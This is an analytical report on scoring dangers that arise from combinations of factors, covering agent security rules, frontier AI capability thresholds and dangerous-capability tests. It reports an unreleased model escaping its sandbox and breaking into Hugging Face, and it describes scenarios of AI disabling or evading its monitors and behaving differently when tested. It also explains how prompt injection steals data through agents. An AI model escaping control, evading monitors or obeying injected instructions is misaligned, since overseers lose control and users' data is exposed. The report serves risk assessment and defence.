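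The method is still changing. SANS, a security training organisation, described an earlier version as an average that included the CVSS score. OWASP calls the current limit on the mitigation factor provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

### Three conditions for data theft

A simpler approach is to name the dangerous combination directly. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for this kind of attack.

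Language models follow instructions in the text they process and cannot reliably tell who wrote them. Anyone who controls a web page or sends an email can therefore include instructions for an agent that reads it. If the agent can also see private data and send information out, it may pass the data to the attacker. An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication.

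This danger arises only when several conditions are present together, and Willison gives some practical evidence for that. Researchers had reported such weaknesses in products from many companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The companies fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Removing that one condition was enough to fix the weakness, even though the models could still follow a stranger's instructions.

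An additive score can represent a danger that arises from a combination of factors, but AIVSS has no separate trait for untrusted content or private data. Blocking an agent's means of sending data out might lower its rating for tools from 1 to 0.5, which would reduce the score of a flaw with base severity 5.0 by only 0.24. To reflect the full benefit, the assessor would also have to lower the base severity.

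The three conditions may come from different tools. A user might connect an agent to one tool that reads private files, another that reads public web pages and a third that sends messages. Each tool might pass a separate review, but together they create the danger. Willison warns that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages users to combine tools in this way. An assessor therefore has to score the whole agent and rescore it whenever someone adds a tool.

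### The Rule of Two

Meta turned a broader version of this idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an agent to have at most two of them within a session:

- it can process untrusted input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a booking. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human supervision or another reliable check. This is a count rule with a cut-off of 3 out of 3.

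Meta modelled its approach on a rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the 2019 version, under which programmers should combine no more than two of three factors: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

For an agent that manages someone's email, Meta describes three ways to comply.

| Property removed | Design |
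|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads messages only from trusted senders |
| Sensitive systems or private data | The agent works in a test environment |
| Changing state or communicating | The agent sends messages only to trusted people, or after a person has approved them |

None of these designs relies on a filter that tries to recognise malicious instructions. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports a study in which researchers kept adjusting their attacks to get past 12 published defences. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A filter may reduce the chance that untrusted content does harm, but it does not remove the condition.

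Following the rule can make an agent less useful. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) considers an agent that fixes faults in a company's software. It may need the company's live data to understand a fault and web searches to learn how an outside system works. It could have both with human approval, but Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without thinking and that constant approval is impractical for some background tasks.

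The order in which an agent has the properties matters, as well as the number. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet first and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before the switch. Over the whole session, this agent has all three properties, but it can never send out the internal data. A list of the properties present during a session would not distinguish it from an agent that could send the data out.

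### When two properties are already dangerous

Willison praised the Rule of Two because it covers attacks other than data theft, but he objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties as safe. He argued that an agent that combines untrusted input with the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

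Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without that property may change things and communicate freely, but only where it can't affect anything important to the user's security, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label for the pairs of properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

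The reply works if developers apply the second property that broadly. An agent that reads public comments and edits a company's public website has no secret information, so a developer might count only two properties. Under Ayzenberg's definition, the website is a sensitive system, which makes three. But the rule then gives the right answer because two of its factors partly overlap, so the power to change something important counts twice, once as access to a sensitive system and once as changing state.

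"Changing state" is also open to interpretation. A commentator asks in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a response to Meta's post, whether the term includes the agent's internal state. This could matter for an agent with long-term memory, because content it stores from an untrusted source might affect a later session that otherwise appears to use only trusted input.

### Unequal points for four factors

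Splitting Meta's third property in two makes the disagreement easier to resolve. Suppose that private data has its narrow meaning, and that an agent is dangerous if it combines untrusted input with either of the following:

- the power to change state
- both private data and external communication.

A weighted sum can represent this rule if untrusted input gets 3 points, changing state 2, private data 1 and communication 1, with a cut-off of 5.

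| Properties of the agent | Weighted points | One point each | Dangerous under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input, changing state | 5 | 2 | yes |
| Untrusted input, private data, communication | 5 | 3 | yes |
| Untrusted input, private data | 4 | 2 | no |
| Untrusted input, communication | 4 | 2 | no |
| Changing state, private data, communication | 4 | 3 | no |

Adding points works here with the weighted score, which gives the right verdict for all 16 possible profiles. The three properties other than untrusted input add up to only 4, so an agent without untrusted input can't reach the cut-off. Equal weighting fails at both 2 and 3 points. A cut-off of 2 catches all five dangerous profiles but also flags six harmless ones. A cut-off of 3 misses the agent that has only untrusted input and the power to change state, and wrongly flags the agent that has everything except untrusted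 input.

The weighted sum works only because both dangers require untrusted input. Agents can also do damage without an attacker. OWASP describes an agent with high privileges that misreads a request to clear a cache of temporary files and deletes the system's main directory. Suppose the designer therefore adds a fifth factor, the absence of backups, and treats it as dangerous when combined with the power to change state.

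No choice of points can represent all three dangers. Untrusted input, private data and communication are dangerous together, and so are changing state and a lack of backups. But exchanging untrusted input for changing state produces two harmless profiles:

- changing state, private data and communication, with trusted input and backups
- untrusted input and no backups, in an agent that can't change anything, see private data or communicate.

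As in the storeroom with two dangerous pairs, the two harmless profiles together contain exactly the same factors as the two dangerous ones. Meta does not claim that its rule covers this kind of danger, and it lists agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve.

A decision tree can represent all three dangers, because each question can depend on the previous answer. The first question would be whether the agent can change state. If it can, it needs further safeguards if its input is untrusted or there are no backups. If it can't, it needs them only if it combines untrusted input, private data and external communication.

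OWASP is working on decision trees for AI agents, based on the existing Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization method. The trees are intended to complement AIVSS by turning severity bands into decisions about what to fix. OWASP also advises organisations to consider how combinations of agents, tools and workflows may create new risks. But if a tree used only the severity band, agent A would still be rated a medium risk and agent B a high one. To correct that, the tree would need separate questions about what each agent can do.

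## Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability in a named domain, such as cyberattacks, at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks, nine of which have such thresholds.

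Separate thresholds avoid one weakness of points systems. In Canada's questionnaire, few points for data can offset many points for impact. With a threshold for each domain, a model's poor hacking ability doesn't offset its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. But a company that checks each domain separately can miss a danger that arises from moderate ability in two of them.

### What triggers stronger safeguards

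OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Reaching High in any domain triggers the requirements in the table, and reaching Critical requires safeguards even during development.

| Domain in which the model reaches High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
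|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | yes | before external release | no |
| Cybersecurity | yes | for external release | for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | yes | no | no |

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the cybersecurity threshold triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that is High in both biology and cybersecurity has to meet both sets of requirements, but OpenAI adds no further requirements for the combination.

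A single domain is also enough for the most serious rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity. The framework is about to change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building.

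The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. Another concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and the last the automation of research. For each threshold, the policy lists the protections Anthropic plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

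Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then defines each level as the "minimal set of capabilities" the model would need to do so. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment.

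Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to "any threat scenario" on the company's list, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

All four companies therefore act on the worst-rated domain instead of adding up ratings across domains. This is essentially a maximum rule, except that the safeguards can also depend on which threshold the model crosses.

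### Just below two thresholds

Suppose a developer rates its models from 0 to 10 for cyberattacks and for manipulating people, and requires stronger safeguards at 8 or above on either scale. A model rated 8 for cyberattacks can break into a well-protected company by finding a technical flaw. A model rated 7 can't, but it could carry out the rest of the attack with a staff password, and a model rated 7 for manipulation can persuade the company's help desk to reset one. A model rated 7 on both scales could therefore break into the company, but the developer wouldn't be required to add stronger safeguards.

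The table assumes that a rating of 8 on either scale is dangerous by itself, and so are two ratings of 7.

| Model | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Dangerous | Maximum rule, cut-off 8 | Sum, cut-off 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | yes | flagged | missed |
| B | 1 | 8 | yes | flagged | missed |
| C | 7 | 7 | yes | missed | flagged |
| D | 5 | 5 | no | not flagged | not flagged |
| E | 7 | 1 | no | not flagged | not flagged |

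The maximum rule misses model C, although C can carry out the same break-in as A. A sum can catch C, but no weighted sum classifies all five models correctly. If A and B both reach the cut-off, so does a model halfway between them, which would score 4.5 on each scale. Model D scores 5 on each, so it would wrongly reach the cut-off too.

The developer could lower both thresholds to 7. That would catch C, but it would also flag E and every other model rated 7 on one scale and below 7 on the other. With whole-number ratings, the developer would flag 14 such harmless profiles to catch one dangerous profile. A joint threshold is more precise because the developer acts only if either rating reaches 8 or both reach 7.

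The number of harmless models that lower thresholds would flag also depends on which profiles occur in practice. If a model that improves in one domain usually improves in the other, ratings of 7 and 7 will be more common than 7 and 1. The gap in the maximum rule is then more serious, but lowering the thresholds is also a better remedy because it flags few harmless models.

Model C might still meet a broadly worded threshold. OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", and a break-in through the help desk arguably qualifies. Testers would see the whole attack succeed if they let the model contact the help desk, but if they measured only its technical skill, they would find that it falls just short.

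They might also lack a manipulation rating to compare it with. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, defines no levels for manipulation. It calls the company's approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### Clauses that join capabilities

The frameworks contain some clauses about combinations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns about cyber ability "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model with both might get around the sandbox that confines it or the software that monitors it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk, including biological ones.

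OpenAI takes a cautious approach to the combination of cyber ability and long-range autonomy. High cyber ability alone triggers its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, whether or not the model also has long-range autonomy. This works for a danger that requires both conditions because the company acts on one without waiting for the other. The drawback is that some models will need safeguards against a danger they do not pose.

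Other clauses add requirements for models that have already crossed a threshold. If a model is High or Critical in any of the three tracked domains and has long-range autonomy, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against misalignment. If a High or Critical model is able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that they would still work. These clauses are useful, but they don't apply to a model just below two thresholds.

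One category that OpenAI is studying covers models' ability to survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources, which could together cause severe harm. Its definition leaves out combinations with the tracked domains, covering only harm that a model could cause "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that needed moderate hacking skill to copy itself would fall outside this definition and might also fall below the cyber threshold.

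Constantin reports that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, making the warning about sandboxes more concrete. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A joint threshold would not have helped if OpenAI had also underestimated the abilities that the threshold was meant to combine.

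OpenAI has since required a new kind of monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at or above a capability level it calls Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. Because the requirement depends on a model's general capability level and not on a particular domain, it could also cover a model that is strong in several areas but just below every domain threshold.

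Anthropic's threshold for sabotage combines three conditions: people rely heavily on the AI system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for acting autonomously and deceptively. Anthropic regards this combination as a plausible route to sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The first two conditions depend on how people use the system, so a model can cross the threshold without changing, and a company could bring it back below the threshold by restricting its access.

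OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control combine abilities in a similar way. Tier 2 describes a model that roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection. If a model needs both abilities to enter the tier, its lower rating determines whether it qualifies, which is the opposite of a maximum rule. This rule suits a danger that requires both autonomy and deception, but it could understate the risk from a very capable model that does not hide what it is doing.

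OpenAI makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than applying the tiers mechanically, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Staff could therefore treat model C as dangerous. But no rule requires them to consider its two ratings together, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they did.

Anthropic comes closest to a general requirement to consider combinations. It promises to publish a risk report every three to six months that analyses each threat separately and then gives an overall assessment. The overall assessment is a natural place to discuss combinations, but the policy gives no method for deriving it from the separate analyses.

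### Meta's route from outcomes to capabilities

The second version of Meta's framework starts with catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, Meta and outside experts develop threat scenarios, which are possible ways of bringing it about. They then identify the capabilities that would enable each scenario and design tests for them.

For example, one outcome is a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or financial losses and is much cheaper or easier because of AI. In the scenario, an AI system helps compromise an organisation with typical defences by chaining several techniques together. Meta's examples of enabling capabilities include running a whole intrusion autonomously, mapping complex networks, and writing large numbers of convincing, personalised phishing messages. Because the scenario includes manipulation, a test based on it could catch a model like C.

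This method can represent combinations that a weighted sum cannot. Meta's loss-of-control scenarios include the following three.

| Scenario | Capabilities Meta lists |
|---|---|
| Tests consistently fail to predict how the AI behaves in use | recognising tests; changing its behaviour during tests |
| The AI disables or corrupts its monitors | recognising monitoring; interfering with monitors |
| The AI evades its monitors | recognising monitoring; changing its behaviour to look compliant |

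Suppose each scenario requires both of its capabilities, and other pairs are harmless. The four capabilities then form two separate dangerous pairs, one for misleading tests and one for disabled monitors. As in the storeroom example, no choice of points for the capabilities can separate these pairs from the harmless ones. Meta's rule avoids this problem because it applies to each scenario separately and is triggered if the model could substantially contribute to any of them.

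Meta describes the capabilities it lists for each scenario as examples, and it withholds the full details while it works out how to balance transparency and security. It does not say that a scenario requires every capability on the list, so outsiders can't tell which combinations Meta tests.

The threshold's wording has also changed. The previous version, which METR quotes, referred to how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Version 2 keeps that phrase for part of its Critical threshold, but its High threshold requires only a substantial contribution. A model could meet the High threshold by supplying one important part of a plan, even if people or other tools supplied the rest.

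To save effort, Meta begins its cyber assessment with simple hacking puzzles. If a model solves fewer than 75% in every category when given ten tries at each puzzle, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not run realistic tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category, the realistic tests are required, and Meta treats it as High until they are complete. This is another maximum rule, but a fairly cautious one, because a model would reach 75% with a success rate of only about 13% per try if all the puzzles were equally hard and the tries independent.

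A model that is weak in every category is unlikely to complete a long attack alone, but it might still contribute if a user or another model supplied the difficult steps. Meta says it "may" explore risks that arise "in combination with other models", by splitting a task between them, but does not promise to do so.

Each of Meta's published scenarios belongs to one domain. The method allows a scenario that needs both biological knowledge and hacking, but someone has to propose it in a workshop. Meta acknowledges that it cannot anticipate every scenario.

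For loss of control, Meta looks for conditions that many scenarios share and does not try to list every harm that might follow. Many routes to catastrophe require developers to lose the ability to understand a system before release or to oversee it afterwards, so Meta tests for threats to those two abilities.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that developers can sign under the AI Act. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define risk tiers "for each identified systemic risk". The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also reflect risk estimates and a model's tendencies. Each risk needs at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

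The measure therefore requires a separate scale for each risk, and a company can comply without defining a tier for any combination of risks. These are minimum requirements, so a company could also identify a combination as a separate systemic risk and define tiers for it, just as a town can give a cold spell with a power cut its own entry in a risk register.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is less specific. It requires large developers to have thresholds for assessing whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but it does not limit each threshold to one domain. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Code and the California law, and the framework still divides the risks into four separate categories.

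### NVIDIA's two scores

The chip company NVIDIA has a framework that calculates scores. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. In the preliminary stage, staff rate a product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes the overall rating.

The table applies this stage to two invented products.

| | Shop camera | Drug research agent |
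|---|---|---|
| Intended use | retail: 1 | healthcare: 3 |
| Capabilities | object detection: 1 | molecule discovery: 3 |
| Autonomy | acts without user approval: 5 | non-deterministic agent: 3 |
| Overall rating | 5 | 3 |
| Sum, for comparison | 7 | 9 |

The shop camera needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, while for the drug research agent, engineering teams document their tests and safeguards and review them periodically. The agent's overall rating would still be 3 if it only detected objects and had no autonomy, because one 3 and two 1s give the same result as three 3s. There are 19 combinations of ratings that produce an overall 3.

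Simkin and colleagues describe an interaction that this rule cannot capture. They say that greater autonomy increases the potential impact of a system's errors, and they treat errors in healthcare as more serious than errors in retail. But raising a healthcare product's autonomy from 1 to 3 leaves its overall rating unchanged.

The maximum rule makes the highest rating hard to avoid. A frontier model automatically gets a 5 because its capabilities are broad and undefined, and a harmless intended use cannot offset that. NVIDIA says it is not currently developing frontier models. It accepts that the simplified ratings have known reliability problems, but considers them a better guide to risk than the amount of computing used in training.

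The detailed stage scores each hazard with the formula

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is worth 0.5, 1 or 2, so scores range from 1 to 64. Higher values for detectability and predictability mean a hazard is harder to detect or predict. Two very different hazards can both score 16.

| | Hidden permanent fault | Frequent intermittent fault |
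|---|---|---|
| Frequency | very low: 1 | high: 4 |
| Duration | permanent: 2 | intermittent: 1 |
| Speed of onset | instantaneous: 2 | rapid: 1 |
| Detectability | latent: 2 | hard to detect: 1 |
| Predictability | random: 2 | uniform: 1 |
| Score | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 |

The two faults can need different responses even though their scores are equal. Staff will see the frequent fault soon after release and can measure whether a repair works. They may not see the hidden one until it has done permanent damage, so they have to look for it in advance.

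Because the three parts are multiplied, a factor matters more when the other parts are high. One extra point of frequency adds 16 to the score of the hidden fault but only 4 to that of the frequent one. Like OWASP's formula for AI agents, this one has no special term for any particular combination. Within each pair of brackets, the factors can offset each other directly, so a permanent harm that develops gradually gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for severity, the same as a temporary harm that strikes instantly.

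The formula also has no factor for how many people a hazard affects. Severity consists only of duration and speed, so a permanent, instantaneous harm gets the same 4 points whether it affects one person or a million.

Even the scale is not entirely consistent. In a template for recording results, Simkin and colleagues give a disinformation hazard a starting score of 49, but no combination of the published values produces that number. The closest possible scores under the formula are 48 and 64. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact figure for a single risk provides little insight and that comparisons between risks and models are far more valuable, but those comparisons depend on the same values.

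Like a risk matrix, the formula scores one hazard at a time, so staff would have to enter a dangerous combination as a separate hazard.

### Grading the frameworks

Some researchers grade the frameworks themselves, and a grade that adds up points can hide a serious gap. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. The overall grade is a weighted average, so high scores on some criteria can offset zeros on others. If all the criteria had equal weight, a framework that omitted when the company would stop training a dangerous model could still score 98%.

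Compensation between criteria matters little to the main finding because the median score is 18%. With equal weights, that equals full marks on about 12 of the 65 criteria, or partial marks on many more, so most frameworks have large gaps whatever the weights. Compensation would matter more if companies improved and began comparing grades of 80 or 90%.

METR's comparison shows how this could happen. It records which of nine elements each framework includes, but doesn't add them up. A reader who added them up would give Amazon's framework eight out of nine, just behind the six frameworks that include all nine. In December 2025, Amazon's framework lacked only conditions for halting development. The frameworks from NVIDIA and Naver, a South Korean technology company, would get five each, but Naver's had conditions for halting a release and not development, while NVIDIA's had conditions for halting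 development and not a release.

Publishing the separate results, as METR does, avoids the problem. A grader who wants a single number could set an override, such as failing any framework that doesn't say when the company would stop.

### The case for separate thresholds

Separate thresholds make it easier to hold a company to its promises. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it could not argue that the model's ratings in other domains made up for this. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. With a total score, the company could more easily have offset the cybersecurity concern by adjusting a weight or relying on better ratings in other domains.

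Separate thresholds for each domain are also easier to test. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it can measure the relevant capabilities and identify a plausible route from them to severe harm. Biology experts can design the biological tests without agreeing with security experts on how many points to assign a cyberattack. Setting a joint threshold for two domains requires specialists in both, who may have no past cases to guide them.

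Many important combinations already fall within a single domain. Microsoft's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, quoted by METR, considers the user's skill and the novelty of the weapon together. It rates a model High if the model gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat or to a moderately skilled person with a known one. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers the whole process from design to use, so a model that is good at only one step would not normally reach it. Which abilities a model combines matters less when the threshold describes more of the complete harmful task.

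This defence works only if the tests are as broad as the thresholds. It is also weaker when an ability in one domain undermines the safeguards in another. For example, a company may rely on monitoring to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, but the model's hacking skills may help it avoid the monitoring. A complete test of biological ability would not reveal this, because the weakness is in the safeguard.

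A company could check for such links without giving up its separate thresholds. OpenAI tracks three domains and is studying five more categories, which together make only 28 pairs. Experts could discuss each pair, note where one ability supplies what the other lacks or weakens the other's safeguards, and add joint thresholds for the few pairs that matter. A model that crossed any single threshold would still need the existing safeguards, so a mistake in a joint threshold could not weaken them.

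## Dangerous-capability tests of single skills and of whole tasks

Developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. These evaluations test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. A component test covers one skill or step, such as finding the flaw in a program. An end-to-end test covers a whole task, such as taking over a company's network, and the model passes only if every step succeeds.

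Component tests are usually cheaper and easier to repeat than tests of the whole task. But a task that needs every step is a conjunctive danger, and high scores on the steps may do little to predict performance on the whole task.

### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model succeeds at each of them 90% of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is

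0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, or 35%.

The average of the ten step scores is still 90%.

| Success rate at each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improving from 90% to 99% at each step turns a model that usually fails the whole task into one that usually succeeds. Improving from 50% to 80% is a larger gain on a component test, but the model still fails the whole task nine times out of ten.

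A model that averages 90% across ten steps can also complete the whole task much less than 35% of the time. If it always succeeds at nine steps and never at the tenth, it never completes the task. When the steps are independent, 35% is the highest completion rate that a 90% average allows.

Adding the logarithms of the steps' success rates, instead of the rates themselves, would give the logarithm of the chance of completing the whole task, but only if the steps are independent. A step with no chance of success then scores minus infinity, which no other step can offset. As with smoking and asbestos, the error comes from adding on the wrong scale.

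Failures at different steps often aren't independent. Suppose the model misunderstands its target in one run out of ten and fails every step of that run, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Each step has a 90% success rate, and so does the whole task. Now suppose that every run fails at exactly one of the task's ten steps, and that each step fails equally often. Each step still has a 90% success rate, but no run succeeds. Step scores of 90% are therefore compatible with a whole-task success rate anywhere from 0% to 90%.

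Retries can close most of the gap. If the model notices each failure and gets a second try with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the task to 90%. Ten attempts at the whole task, each with a 35% chance of success, give a 99% chance of at least one success, which is enough for an attacker who can fail without anyone noticing. Retries don't help if the model fails because it lacks knowledge that it will still lack on the next try.

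Human help matters most where the model is weakest. If a task requires ten independent steps, and a model succeeds 95% of the time on nine of them and 10% of the time on the other, it completes the task about 6% of the time. If a person reliably does the hard step, the success rate rises to about 63%. If the person does one of the easy steps instead, it stays below 7%.

### When one failed step is enough

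*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies use both kinds of test. In a "bottleneck assessment", they test for a skill that experts believe users lack and would need to cause severe harm. If the model can't supply that skill, and users can't get it elsewhere, high scores on every other skill don't matter. A test of a single skill can therefore rule out a danger that requires several skills together, provided the experts have picked a real bottleneck. If the model does have the skill, the company learns only that one obstacle is gone.

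A threat simulation assessment tests a substantial part of a harmful scenario from start to finish. It doesn't depend on experts having guessed the bottleneck correctly, but it takes more work. In the sequence the Forum describes, a company first compares a new model with earlier ones, then looks for remaining bottlenecks, and runs simulations if it can't identify any. In practice, companies may run the tests in parallel, and the two kinds aren't always clearly distinct.

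### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills both individually and in whole tasks. Its tests of single skills include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. For whole tasks, it builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

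In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded in 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag attempts. It was also the first model to finish the whole attack in The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The average number of steps doesn't show how differently the runs ended. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. The newer model's advantage came largely from the few runs it completed, which are the ones that matter to a network's owner.

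Multiplying component scores would have badly underestimated the danger here. If each of the 32 steps had been as hard as an expert-level challenge, and the model had no retries, it would have completed about one run in 24,000. Most of the steps were presumably easier, and the model could retry within a run.

An end-to-end test can also miss skills that a model has. Mythos Preview failed to complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Because it got stuck in the office part of the network, AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model might still have helped someone who already had access to those systems.

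By May, the single-skill tests were close to the limit of what they could measure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six single-skill tasks that would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. But GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version also became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs.

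AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

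| Month in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

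Small differences in the table mean little. With ten runs per model, chance alone could easily produce 3 successes for one model and 6 for an equally good one. The change from April to December is far too large for chance to explain, especially since the December network was harder.

Even Zero Energy left out some of what a real attacker would face, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a stage AISI had meant to include. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to incidents. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. Each gap removes a condition that a real attack might have to meet. For example, if defenders had an even chance of catching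 the intruder, a model that always beats the range would succeed only half the time.

The same model can look less capable on component tests. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, again without planted weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, although it beat Zero Energy in every completed run. One likely reason for the difference is that there are often several ways through a network, and an attacker needs only one. If a step can be done in three independent ways, each with a 50% chance of success, the attacker has about an 88% chance of getting past it. A model's failure on a hard component test is therefore reassuring only if there is no easier way to get past that step.

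Sceptics think such tests exaggerate the danger. As Epoch AI, a research group, describes their argument, GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. A real attack does need more than ability, including someone who wants to carry it out and a way past the developer's safeguards. But the absence of a catastrophe after one launch is weak evidence about rare events, and the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face came later in 2026.

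### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, tests of single skills have so far produced more alarming results than tests of practical work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and at laboratory troubleshooting.

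Novices can use this knowledge in computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience, for eight sets of such tasks, none of which required physical lab work. Those who had AI were about four times as accurate as those who did not.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus.

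| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but this did not lead to more completions of the core sequence. Neither difference in the table was statistically significant.

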